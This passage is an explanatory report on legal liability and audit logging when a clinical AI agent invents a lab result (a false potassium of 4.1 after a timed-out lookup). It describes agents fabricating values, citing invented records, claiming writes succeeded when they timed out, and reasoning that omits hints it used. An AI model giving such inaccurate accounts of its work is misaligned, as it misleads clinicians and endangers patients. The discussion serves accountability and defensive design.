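A careless doctor is liable only if the carelessness caused the injury. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened even if the doctor had taken proper care. That depends on what checking the value would have shown.

| What a check would have found | What the patient must show |
|---|---|
| A filed result of 2.9 | The doctor would have corrected the potassium before giving digoxin |
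| A pending result | The doctor would have waited for it, and it would have been low |
| No test that day | The doctor would have ordered one, and it would have been low |
| A filed result of 4.1, which the agent matched by chance | Causation fails, because the true value supported the same prescription |

The potassium case is the first of these and the easiest for the patient to prove. Breach is also easier to prove because the true value was available, so checking it would have been quick.

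If the laboratory system had stayed down all morning, a check would have shown only that the result was unavailable. The patient would then have to argue that digoxin could have waited. That argument is good when the drug is for long-term control of the heart rate but weaker in an emergency.

The patient must also link the low potassium to the injury, usually by showing that it was more likely than not the cause. Suppose a dangerous rhythm occurs in 2 of 100 similar patients on digoxin with normal potassium and in 6 of 100 whose potassium is 2.9. Four of those six cases (67%) would then be due to the low potassium, so causation is more likely than not. If the rhythm occurred in only 3 of 100 patients in the second group, one case in three would be due to the low potassium, and the statistics alone would not be enough. Evidence about the individual patient, such as a digoxin blood level and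 a heart tracing, could change either result. Some states also let patients recover part of their loss when negligence only reduced their chance of a better outcome.

The doctor might argue that a potassium of 2.9 can disturb the heart rhythm even without digoxin. This would not help much, because the false 4.1 was also why nobody treated the low potassium.

To hold the doctor who signed the note liable for harm from a dose that a colleague ordered later, the patient must also show that the colleague would have acted differently if the note had read "potassium not retrieved". The colleague would probably have opened the laboratory results or ordered a test, so marking the value as missing could have prevented the injury.

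### How professional guidance may change the standard

Professional guidance does not bind a court, but expert witnesses cite it to show what competent clinicians do. It may now count for more in US courts, because in 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of malpractice law that relies less on custom and gives more room to evidence-based guidelines. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence state courts. English courts can also reject poor customs. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice, but *Bolitho* (1997) requires that opinion to withstand logical analysis.

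The AMA's recent statements could help either the patient or the physician. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool and that physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care (AMA). A patient's expert could quote this against a doctor who signed without looking. In November, the AMA called for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also called for disclosure of each product's limitations.

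Those proposals are not law. Even if a state enacted them, the phrase "as intended" could exclude the potassium case. Many products come with instructions to verify the output before using it, and a doctor who skipped that step would arguably not have used the agent as intended. The AMA also represents the doctors patients would sue, so a court may give its views on liability less weight than its clinical guidance.

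The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* has a more useful proposal for filled gaps, which is to label AI-generated output clearly and include the algorithm's level of confidence. If such labels became normal, a doctor who ignored one that read "no source found" would have little defence. If the software showed no label, the doctor could more easily argue that nothing had signalled a need to check, and the patient's lawyer would have more reason to pursue the hospital or the software maker.

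If future guidance required doctors to "verify all AI output", most would routinely break the rule, and each breach could be used as evidence against them. They could realistically follow a rule limited to unlinked values and the results behind high-risk orders, and that rule would have led the doctor to the 2.9.

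## When the hospital or the software maker is liable

A patient injured by a false potassium value can also sue the hospital that deployed the agent and the company that made it. Either claim can succeed even if the doctor is also at fault, because several parties can be liable for the same injury.

### What makes a hospital liable

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. If the hospital employs the doctor who ordered digoxin without opening the laboratory results, it owes damages for that doctor's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many US doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital can still be liable for the negligence of a contractor it presented to patients as its own, which often happens in emergency departments.

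The AI agent is not an employee, and US law does not treat software as a person that can be negligent. If a jury finds that every clinician acted reasonably, the hospital is not vicariously liable, even though its AI agent invented the value. The patient must then prove that the hospital itself was negligent.

Courts have recognised claims against hospitals for breaching their own duties to patients at least since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), decided by the Illinois Supreme Court. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four such duties: to maintain safe facilities and equipment, to select competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. States differ in how many of these they accept. A hospital's decisions about an AI agent mostly involve the duties concerning equipment,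 oversight and rules.

| Decision | What the patient's lawyer would look for | The hospital's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Published tests in which agents failed when their tools broke | Those tests used other models |
| Testing it | No trial with an empty search, a pending result or a timeout | The maker had tested it, and no rule required more |
| Configuring it | A template that accepts only a number, or source links switched off | Those were the maker's defaults |
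| Monitoring it | Staff reports of invented values that nobody followed up | There were few reports, and none involved harm |

The published failure rates are evidence that a careful hospital could have known about the risk, even though they can't establish how often a particular product invents results. That makes it harder to excuse the lack of a local test. Staff can run one with little effort by disconnecting the laboratory feed in a practice copy of the EHR, asking the agent for today's potassium and reading what it writes.

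Error reports that the hospital ignored are the most damaging evidence, because they concern the product it uses. A hospital that received three complaints about invented results and left the agent running can't argue that the problem was unforeseeable. A policy that "clinicians must verify all output" wouldn't help much either if the hospital gave them no time to do so.

### Lowe v. Cerner

The closest US precedent on the maker's liability is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), which concerns ordinary order-entry software. In April 2016, a surgeon at Virginia Hospital Center removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea, and ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. and selected "once" from a menu. Because of that selection, the software scheduled the monitoring to start at 10:00 the next morning,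 a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy, but the order screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

The true start time appeared on a later list of 30 orders, but she would have had to scroll to see it, and the software let her sign all 30 together. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. The surgeon found him unresponsive at about 10:30 a.m., and he suffered permanent brain damage.

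Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and separately sued the software's maker, Cerner, for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, partly because the hospital had chosen the default. Yeary (2020), on a defence lawyers' blog, discussed that ruling as a case about changes users make after a sale. The appeals court reversed the ruling two to one and sent the case back for trial, pointing out that Cerner itself had built the misleading time display and the group signature. The appeals court's opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

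In the potassium case, too, the screen showed the doctor a reassuring value, the correct one was available elsewhere in the system, and the doctor could sign without seeing the correct one.

The majority allowed the family to prove a design defect through industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations, even though the software was federally certified. One expert relied on a usability protocol from NIST, the US standards institute, and identified "Inadequate Feedback About Automation" as a cause of the error. That phrase also describes an agent that hides a timeout. The majority also held that the family did not have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon and nurses. To escape liability by blaming them, Cerner would have to show that its own negligence had not contributed at all.

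Judge Wilkinson dissented because he saw the hospital staff as the immediate cause; they had also missed a second monitoring order and a scheduled check of vital signs. He also noted that staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident. An agent maker could also point to a clean history, but that is less persuasive when the agent fills gaps in records, because clinicians rarely notice an invented value that looks normal.

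### Whether an agent is a product

In many states, the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, so the patient does not have to prove negligence. It therefore matters whether software counts as a product. *Lowe* is weak authority on this question. Virginia does not allow strict product liability, so the family sued for negligence, and nobody seems to have disputed that the software was a product, as Boranian (2022) noted.

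Most earlier US decisions suggested that intangible information is not a product, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). Lawsuits over chatbots are now testing that view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product insofar as her claims concerned alleged defects in its design, not the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*).

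Under that distinction, the patient's lawyer would do better to argue that the software discarded an error message and then required a number than to argue only that "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" was false. The maker would reply that the harm came from the content of a sentence, and might cite *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not strictly liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its guide. But an agent that looks up a potassium result is more like an aeronautical chart, a technical tool for pilots that the court contrasted with the book. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might, like a chart, be a product.

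More rulings may follow, but the law is unsettled. Courts have typically viewed software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge let a related suit continue, but ruled only on whether it should wait for a state case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

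In a July 2026 complaint, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)). The dispute is about advice to a patient, so even a ruling for him would not settle how courts should treat a false chart value shown to a doctor.

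### Three claims against the maker

In a **design defect** claim, the patient argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and in many states must identify a safer design. In West Virginia, that design must be feasible and substantially reduce the risk, but it need not eliminate it, according to McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law*. For a clinical agent, the obvious alternative is ordinary code that copies the number from the retrieved record and writes "not found" when there is none.

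The maker might reply that safeguards can backfire, as the checking layer MedGuard did for some of the models Zhan and colleagues tested. The patient's expert would therefore do better to test the alternative on the maker's own product than to rely on a benchmark.

To prove failure to warn, the patient must show that the maker knew or had reason to know of the danger and did not take reasonable care to warn users. In *Lowe*, a single complaint was enough to let a jury decide whether Cerner had notice. A doctor at another hospital had reported in 2009 that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day, and Cerner responded by making the start time more visible at that hospital. A maker that stops its agent from inventing results for one customer but does not tell the others would be in a similar position.

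The patient must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. A claim against Boston Scientific failed because the patient could not prove that she or her doctor had relied on the product's directions (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Judgment for Boston Scientific*). A patient whose doctor never opened the agent's manual would have the same difficulty. The patient could more easily argue that the doctor would have read "potassium not retrieved" in the note itself.

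**Negligent misrepresentation.** Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, applies when someone negligently gives false information, another person reasonably relies on it, and physical harm results. The false information could be a sales claim that every value comes from the chart, if the hospital relied on that claim when deciding how much checking to require. The patient could also argue that the invented 4.1 was itself the maker's statement, but that argument is largely untested. Relying on the sales claim is safer because a person wrote it and the company approved it.

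### Defences that depend on the doctor

The learned intermediary doctrine lets the maker of a prescription drug or device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The maker of a clinical AI agent could try to invoke the doctrine too, but it is uncertain whether courts would extend it to software that is not a medical device.

Even if they did, the doctrine would protect a maker only if it had adequately warned the doctor. A doctor would not learn from the warning "AI can make mistakes" that the agent may report a result after a failed search. The doctrine also is not normally a defense to a design defect claim, and it fits poorly when a patient uses a record assistant directly.

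Makers also rely on contract terms that require a clinician to review all output. The patient never agreed to those terms, so they do not waive the patient's claim, but they can help the maker show that it gave a warning and that the doctor misused the product. A similar licence helped the developer in the Alabama heart-screening case. But Cerner's software also required the surgeon to approve her orders, and the *Lowe* majority still thought a jury could find the design defective. A maker should expect some doctors to sign without checking, especially if its advertising promises to save them time.

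A related defence is that the hospital was a sophisticated user that already understood the danger. The Fourth Circuit noted that Cerner would have to prove this if it raised the defence at trial. An agent maker would have a good argument if it had given the hospital test results on failed lookups. Without them, it would be hard to claim that the hospital knew more about the software than its maker did.

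### Preemption and the cost of staying outside device regulation

Federal law can block, or preempt, some state-law claims about medical devices. Under 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), states may not impose device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The effect depends on whether the agent is a device and how it reached the market.

| Status of the agent | Effect on a patient's claims |
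|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Most design and warning claims fail under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but claims that match a federal requirement can survive |
| Device with 510(k) clearance, based on similarity to an existing device | Most claims survive under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
| New type of device with De Novo authorisation | Unsettled, and likely to depend on how specific FDA's controls are |
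| Device under enforcement discretion | Little or no preemption, because FDA has not reviewed the product |
| Not a device | Section 360k(a) does not apply |

A maker that keeps its chart summariser outside device regulation saves the cost of FDA review but gives up any chance of using this defence. The loss may be small in practice, because few agents are likely to go through premarket approval, the only route that reliably provides strong protection.

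The loss of evidence may matter more, because a regulated maker has design-control files that can show how it tested failed lookups. Some states also favour makers that meet federal standards. Texas, for example, presumes that a maker is not liable if its design complied with a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, although the patient can rebut this. A maker whose software is not a device has no FDA device standard to cite.

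FDA clearance does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability, though. In a 2016 case about surgical mesh, the Fourth Circuit upheld a decision to keep the jury from hearing evidence of 510(k) clearance on the question of design defect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisson v. C. R. Bard*.

A patient can also use the maker's position on device status against it. If the company avoided regulation by asserting that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, the patient's lawyer can ask why the note omitted the failed search.

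### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, while US courts are still debating the question. Under the directive, a software maker is liable for personal injury caused by a defect, without proof of fault. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text provided, because of a later correction, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

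An agent already on sale by then remains under the 1985 directive, unless a substantial modification makes it a new product. Replacing the language model could count as such a modification if it increases the risk of invented values in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment.

A maker's best argument that the directive doesn't cover its agent is that "information" is still not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice. But the patient's complaint would be about how the agent ran, and under the directive, software can cause damage "through its execution". A tool that hospitals buy to retrieve results is also quite different from a newspaper column.

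A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions make this easier to prove for a filled gap:

- Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, which would include a hospital server that times out.
- A product that relies on internet access may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails.
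- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A maker remains liable for unexpected behaviour that its design allows.

The directive also makes it easier for the patient to get evidence. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as tool-call logs and test results, in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, or if the patient shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm the patient suffered. Missing logs can be such a breach where the law requires logging, so the AI Act's logging duty will strengthen this presumption when it takes effect.

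When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that it is likely. Freshfields' *Product risks today* calls this "remarkably claimant-friendly" and warns that courts may use it to avoid examining difficult technical evidence. The maker can still rebut every presumption, perhaps with a complete log showing that the agent retrieved exactly what the laboratory had filed.

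Two common defences are weaker than in the US. The maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a doctor also made a mistake, and it cannot escape liability by blaming a software update it controls. It can argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but published research on invented output makes that argument difficult.

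A hospital that builds its own agent may also face strict liability as its maker, because the directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the hospital only buys an agent, a patient's claim against it will usually depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have helped with such claims, but it withdrew them in 2025, and members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Only four of 50 countries in a 2025 WHO Europe survey had liability standards for harm from AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

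### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had drafts, while Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

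If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law consistently with the directive where they can, but that may not help patients if the law clearly excludes software.

The rules will also differ between countries after adoption. Finland will not let makers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and proposals in Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to show that proving their case is excessively difficult.

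Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software.

### Contract terms and insurance

The contract between the hospital and the maker cannot take away the patient's claims, but it can determine who ultimately pays. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a hospital that pays $300,000 a year for an agent could recover at most $300,000 from the maker after a multimillion-dollar injury, unless the contract sets a higher cap for harm to patients.

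A small software maker may be unable to honor an indemnity without insurance. Its technology liability policy may exclude bodily injury, and its general liability policy may exclude professional services or software errors, so both might exclude the potassium case. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. A hospital should read the maker's exclusions as well as the certificate that states the policy limit, and check its own malpractice policy for similar exclusions.

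In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in existing business insurance policies. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance in light of the directive, along with contract terms on indemnities, software updates and access to information.

The contract should include a separate clause on access to the logs. If the maker hosts the agent, the maker may hold the only proof that the potassium search timed out. A court can order the maker to produce the log, but the maker can't comply if it has already deleted the log under its normal schedule. The hospital can avoid this by requiring the maker to send it a continuous copy of the logs, including after the contract ends.

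### The potassium case under two contracts

Suppose a US jury awards the patient $4 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 50% to the agent maker. Suppose also that, as in some states, each defendant owes the patient only its own share. The hospital pays the doctor's share as well as its own because it employs the doctor. The EHR vendor owes nothing because its server correctly reported the timeout.

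| Term | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Hospital covers the maker for all claims from clinical use | Each party pays for its own share of fault |
| Cap on what the maker owes the hospital | $300,000 | $5 million for patient injury |
| Insurance | No requirement | Maker carries $5 million with no AI exclusion |
| Logs | Maker keeps them for 30 days | Hospital receives a continuous copy |
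| Final cost to the hospital | $4 million | $2 million |
| Final cost to the maker | Nothing | $2 million |

Under Contract A, the maker pays the patient $2 million and then recovers it from the hospital. The hospital might challenge the indemnity, since some states will not enforce a promise to cover another party's negligence unless the wording is explicit.

The logs affect the result because the jury can assign fault only on the evidence it sees. Suppose the hospital had no logs to prove the timeout, and the jury assigned the maker 20% of the fault instead of 50%. The hospital's cost would rise from $2 million to $3.2 million, even with Contract B's other terms in place.

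If the same injury happened in Germany under the new rules, the patient could recover full compensation from the maker despite the doctor's mistake. The directive bars the maker from limiting that claim by contract, but not from seeking the money from the hospital afterwards. Under a contract like A, the hospital could therefore still bear the whole loss if the indemnity were enforceable under German law.

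## What the audit trail must record

The audit trail should be a time-stamped log of what the agent requested, received, generated and wrote, and of who reviewed its work. It should include failed searches, because an investigator needs a record of the failed search to prove that an agent invented a potassium value. US law requires hospitals to log activity in their record systems, but not in enough detail to show where a sentence in a note came from.

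### What HIPAA requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy and security of patient data. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals and to companies that handle patient data for them, which usually includes the maker of a hosted agent. Under 45 CFR 164.312, a hospital must:

- give each user a unique name or number, so that it can trace activity to that user
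- have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data
- protect that data from "improper alteration or destruction"

The rule leaves each hospital to decide, after assessing its risks, which fields its log must contain. Many hospitals record little more than who opened which chart and when.

The duty to protect data from improper alteration probably doesn't cover an invented result. HIPAA defines integrity as the property that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". An agent with permission to draft notes is authorised to write in them, even when the number it writes is false, and the laboratory's own result of 2.9 stays in the record unchanged.

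45 CFR 164.308 requires hospitals to review their activity records regularly. Reviewers typically look for staff who open the charts of neighbours or celebrities. They could also look for values without a source, but only if the log has a field for the source.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules in January 2025. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) reports that HHS has since taken the final rule off its current agenda, which delays it to July 2027 at the earliest.

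### What certified record systems must log after HTI-5

A second set of rules applies to the EHR software. ONC, the HHS office for health information technology, runs a voluntary certification programme, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Three of the certification criteria, in 45 CFR 170.315, concern audit logs.

| Criterion | What the software must do |
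|---|---|
| (d)(2) Auditable events and tamper-resistance | Record actions on health information, prevent the software from changing or deleting the log, and detect alterations |
| (d)(3) Audit reports | Let a user produce a report for a chosen period and sort its entries |
| (d)(10) Auditing actions | Meet a shorter version of (d)(2), which some software modules can use instead |

The standard behind these criteria, ASTM E2147, covers the date and time, the patient, the user, the type of action (such as a query or a change) and the data involved. A related rule, 45 CFR 170.210(g), requires synchronised clocks so that an investigator can match entries from different systems.

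In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have abolished all three criteria along with the rest of the programme's 13 privacy and security criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists (d)(2) and (d)(3) among the removals. The final rule of October 2026 kept all 13. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, ONC kept them because most commenters opposed the removals. Healthcare providers feared that they would have to check for these features themselves and that developers would stop offering them. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand features in a contract.

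HTI-5 changed the decision support criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). Since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", such as who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026)). According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covers models that learn relationships from training data, whatever their purpose or level of risk. That is broad enough to include a language model that supports clinical decisions.

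HTI-5 removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the tool's risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had seen too little benefit to justify the cost and concluded that busy clinicians rarely used the information. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

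The source attributes would not have helped to trace the invented potassium value, because they described a tool in general and not its output for one patient. But since their removal, a hospital that wants to know how a maker validated its agent has to ask for that information in the contract.

The same criterion provides for an exportable record of users' feedback on decision support, including the intervention, action taken, user, date and location. Pennic does not list this record among the removals. But the record is meant for rule-based support, such as an alert for low potassium, and would not show that the alert had used an invented potassium value of 4.1.

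Certification also leaves out many agents because it applies to the EHR. A separate agent that connects to the EHR through FHIR needs no certificate and has no certified log of its own. More agents may soon write to charts this way. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC wants FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions" and expects developers to combine them with the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools.

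### What an access log cannot prove

Suppose the EHR's log shows that an agent queried the laboratory results of patient 1234 at 09:02, and the agent's note reads "K 4.1 mmol/L, today". The entry fits at least four histories:

- The agent retrieved a potassium of 4.1.
- It retrieved 2.9 and misreported it.
- It retrieved 4.1 from an older result and changed the date.
- It retrieved nothing and made up the number.

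The hospital needs to tell these errors apart because each calls for a different repair. A misreported value suggests a fault in the model, a wrong date may indicate one in the query, and a value invented after a timeout suggests one in the software's error handling.

An access log can expose the most obvious fabrications. If an assistant describes findings from a heart scan but a complete log contains no request for any record, the assistant did not get those findings from the chart during that session.

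### The questions an investigator asks

A fuller audit trail would answer the questions a safety officer or an expert witness would ask about the 4.1. The right-hand column shows how much of each answer the HIPAA and certification rules already cover. Anything beyond that is a recommendation, not a legal duty.

| Question | Field to record | Covered by US log rules |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent ask for? | The exact query | Only that a query took place |
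| What came back? | The raw response, its status and the number of matches | No |
| Where did this value come from? | A link from each value to its source record | No |
| What kind of value is it? | Its class: retrieved, calculated, inferred or absent | No |
| What produced it? | The versions of the model, prompt, template and tools | Only the user's identity |
| What did the reviewer see and change? | The displayed text, the records opened and the edits | Only that the user viewed or changed the entry |
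| What entered the chart? | The final write, confirmed by reading it back | Only that the user created or changed the entry |

The audit trail must record the exact query, because a small error in a query can make existing data look absent. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contains 18,000 chart-search tasks built from the records of 225 synthetic patients. In one kind of task, the agent must determine whether a patient received a vaccine at the most recent completed visit. FHIR gives such a visit the status "finished", and "completed" is not a valid visit status. When the researchers told the agents this, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right answer with the right citations after a full search rose from 40.7% to 51.3%.

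The same hint made another result worse. When the chart did not contain enough evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly reported this in 49.2% of cases without the hint but in only 29.3% with it. The researchers explain that a failed search can produce the right answer by luck, because an agent that finds nothing reports a lack of evidence without having looked at the relevant records. An investigator who sees only "no potassium result found" needs the query to tell whether the search was sound.

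The audit trail should record both the server's raw response and what the software passed to the model. The two differ if the software shortens a long table or replaces a detailed error with a generic one. The response's status and result count distinguish an empty result from a timeout, and a link to a next page shows that the agent saw only part of the list. Cuturrufo and colleagues accept a claim that something is absent from the record only if a single response contained every match within the required scope. Hospitals could also accept a complete set of pages, but they should still require that it contain every match within that scope.

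Each value in the note needs a link to the version of the record it came from. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether the agent misread a result or the laboratory corrected it later. The link should lead to the stored record and not just to the tool's reply, since a tool can insert a default value of its own.

A program has to create the link, and it must check more than the digits. A normal result for albumin, a blood protein, is often 4.1 g/dL, so a search for "4.1" in the agent's input could find an albumin result and approve an invented potassium result of 4.1. The program should match the patient, test code, unit, status and time, much as Zhan and colleagues did when they defined valid evidence.

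The audit trail must record each value's class, which is retrieved, calculated, inferred or absent. A retrieved value matches a linked record, and may be carried forward from an old letter if it keeps its original date. A calculated value needs its formula and inputs, and an inferred value needs its inputs and a label. "Absent" means the lookup gave no usable result, and the trail should include the reason. If the note contains a number where the trail has "absent", the agent has filled a gap.

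Running the agent again may not reproduce an error, as the evaluation of Epic's summary tool showed, so the audit trail should identify the exact model release, its settings, the prompt, the note template and the software that handles tool calls. A product name is too vague, because the maker may have replaced the model behind it several times in a year.

The audit trail should also cover the doctor's review of the agent's text. For a temporary summary, it has to include the text displayed, because the chart has no copy. For a note, it should include both the draft and the signed version, so that readers can tell the agent's words from the doctor's edits. It should also show which source records the doctor opened. A long time on the page is weak evidence that the doctor checked the text, since the doctor may have been on the phone.

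An agent may report that it saved an order when the request timed out, so after the final write the software should read the chart again and log what it finds. When Zhan and colleagues removed the part of MedGuard that resolves uncertain writes, the rate of safe success fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points in three of the four models they tested.

### Why the model's own account is not evidence

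The agent's own account of where it got the potassium value cannot replace a log of its searches. If asked, the agent would probably name a plausible source, such as "this morning's basic metabolic panel", because a blood panel is the most likely source of a potassium result. But a language model generates that answer in the same way as it generated the 4.1, and unless the software gives it the log, it has no record of the failed search to consult.

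The reasoning a model writes before answering is not a reliable record of how it reached the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more accurately, but an investigator cannot tell from the text alone whether a particular explanation is true.

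The agent's reasoning can still provide leads, so the hospital should keep it if the maker makes it available. A line such as "the lookup timed out, so I will assume a normal value" would show the investigator where to look, but the absence of such a line does not prove that the agent assumed nothing.

Citations written by the model have the same weakness, because a model can invent a record number. *PatientFlowSynth* therefore counts a cited record only if its number appeared in a tool's response during the task. A statement can still be wrong even if its citation is genuine. In one example, an agent retrieved and cited the correct record of an HPV vaccination with the status "not-done", but reported conflicting evidence when it should have reported that the patient had not received the vaccine.

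Researchers can judge an agent well without relying on its explanations. *CliniCARE-Bench* logs every retrieval and calculation so others can replay them, and scores the investigation without inspecting the model's private reasoning. The logs revealed faults that the answers alone did not show. When the researchers credited only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. In the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved such a shortcut.

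### Recording the fields in FHIR

Hospitals can record most of this in existing FHIR formats. A trail for filled gaps needs both AuditEvent, which records events, including failed searches, and Provenance, which records the origin of data that exists, such as a note.

| Field | Where it fits in FHIR |
|---|---|
| Exact query | AuditEvent, in `entity.query` |
| Status of the response | AuditEvent, in `outcome` |
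| Number of matches | AuditEvent, in `entity.detail` |
| Raw response | A separate store, to which the AuditEvent refers |
| Source link | Provenance, in `entity`, with the role "source" |
| Reason for a missing value | `dataAbsentReason` |
| Model and prompt versions | A Device record, to which Provenance refers |
| Reviewer | Provenance, as an `agent` who verified the entry |
| Final write | Provenance, in `target`, with the version of the entry |

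If the agent had retrieved the laboratory's 2.9 and put it in the note, a shortened Provenance record might look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{"reference": "DocumentReference/note-77/_history/1"}],
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T09:02:56Z",
  "agent": [{"who": {"reference": "Device/agent-07"}}],
  "entity": [{"role": "source",
              "what": {"reference": "Observation/k-551/_history/1"}}]
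}
```

In this example, the target is the note, the agent is the software, and the source, listed under "entity", is version 1 of the potassium result. After a timeout, the software would have no potassium record to list there. The example links the whole note to one result. To trace each number, the software needs a separate link for each passage, and HL7 has extensions that let a reference point to part of a record.

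The missing-data code "error" suits a timeout, but the agent should not file a new potassium Observation with that code in the laboratory's part of the chart. The laboratory has a valid result, and a newer, empty entry could hide it. It is safer to keep the code in the audit trail and write "potassium not retrieved" in the note.

HL7's vocabulary also includes a security label, AIAST, for data that an AI system has asserted. HL7's draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, combines such labels with Provenance and a description of the model. The draft may change, so developers should check the current version before building on it.

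The label helps find every entry that an agent touched, but it doesn't show which values the agent filled in. A note with a correct potassium of 2.9 and a note with an invented one of 4.1 would both carry it. FHIR also has no obvious code for the four classes of value, so a hospital and its vendor would probably have to agree on their own codes.

A given EHR may not use all of an existing format. The federal core data set for health records has long included provenance, but mainly the author's organisation and the time of entry, which don't show which laboratory result a sentence came from. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask the vendor to export the Provenance and AuditEvent records for a sample note and check whether they include the source links.

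### The potassium case in two logs

An ordinary access log of the morning in the potassium case might look like this.

| Time | User | Action | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | agent-07 | Query | Laboratory results, patient 1234 |
| 09:02:58 | agent-07 | Create | Draft note, patient 1234 |
| 09:14:20 | Doctor | View | Draft note, patient 1234 |
| 09:15:02 | Doctor | Sign | Note, patient 1234 |
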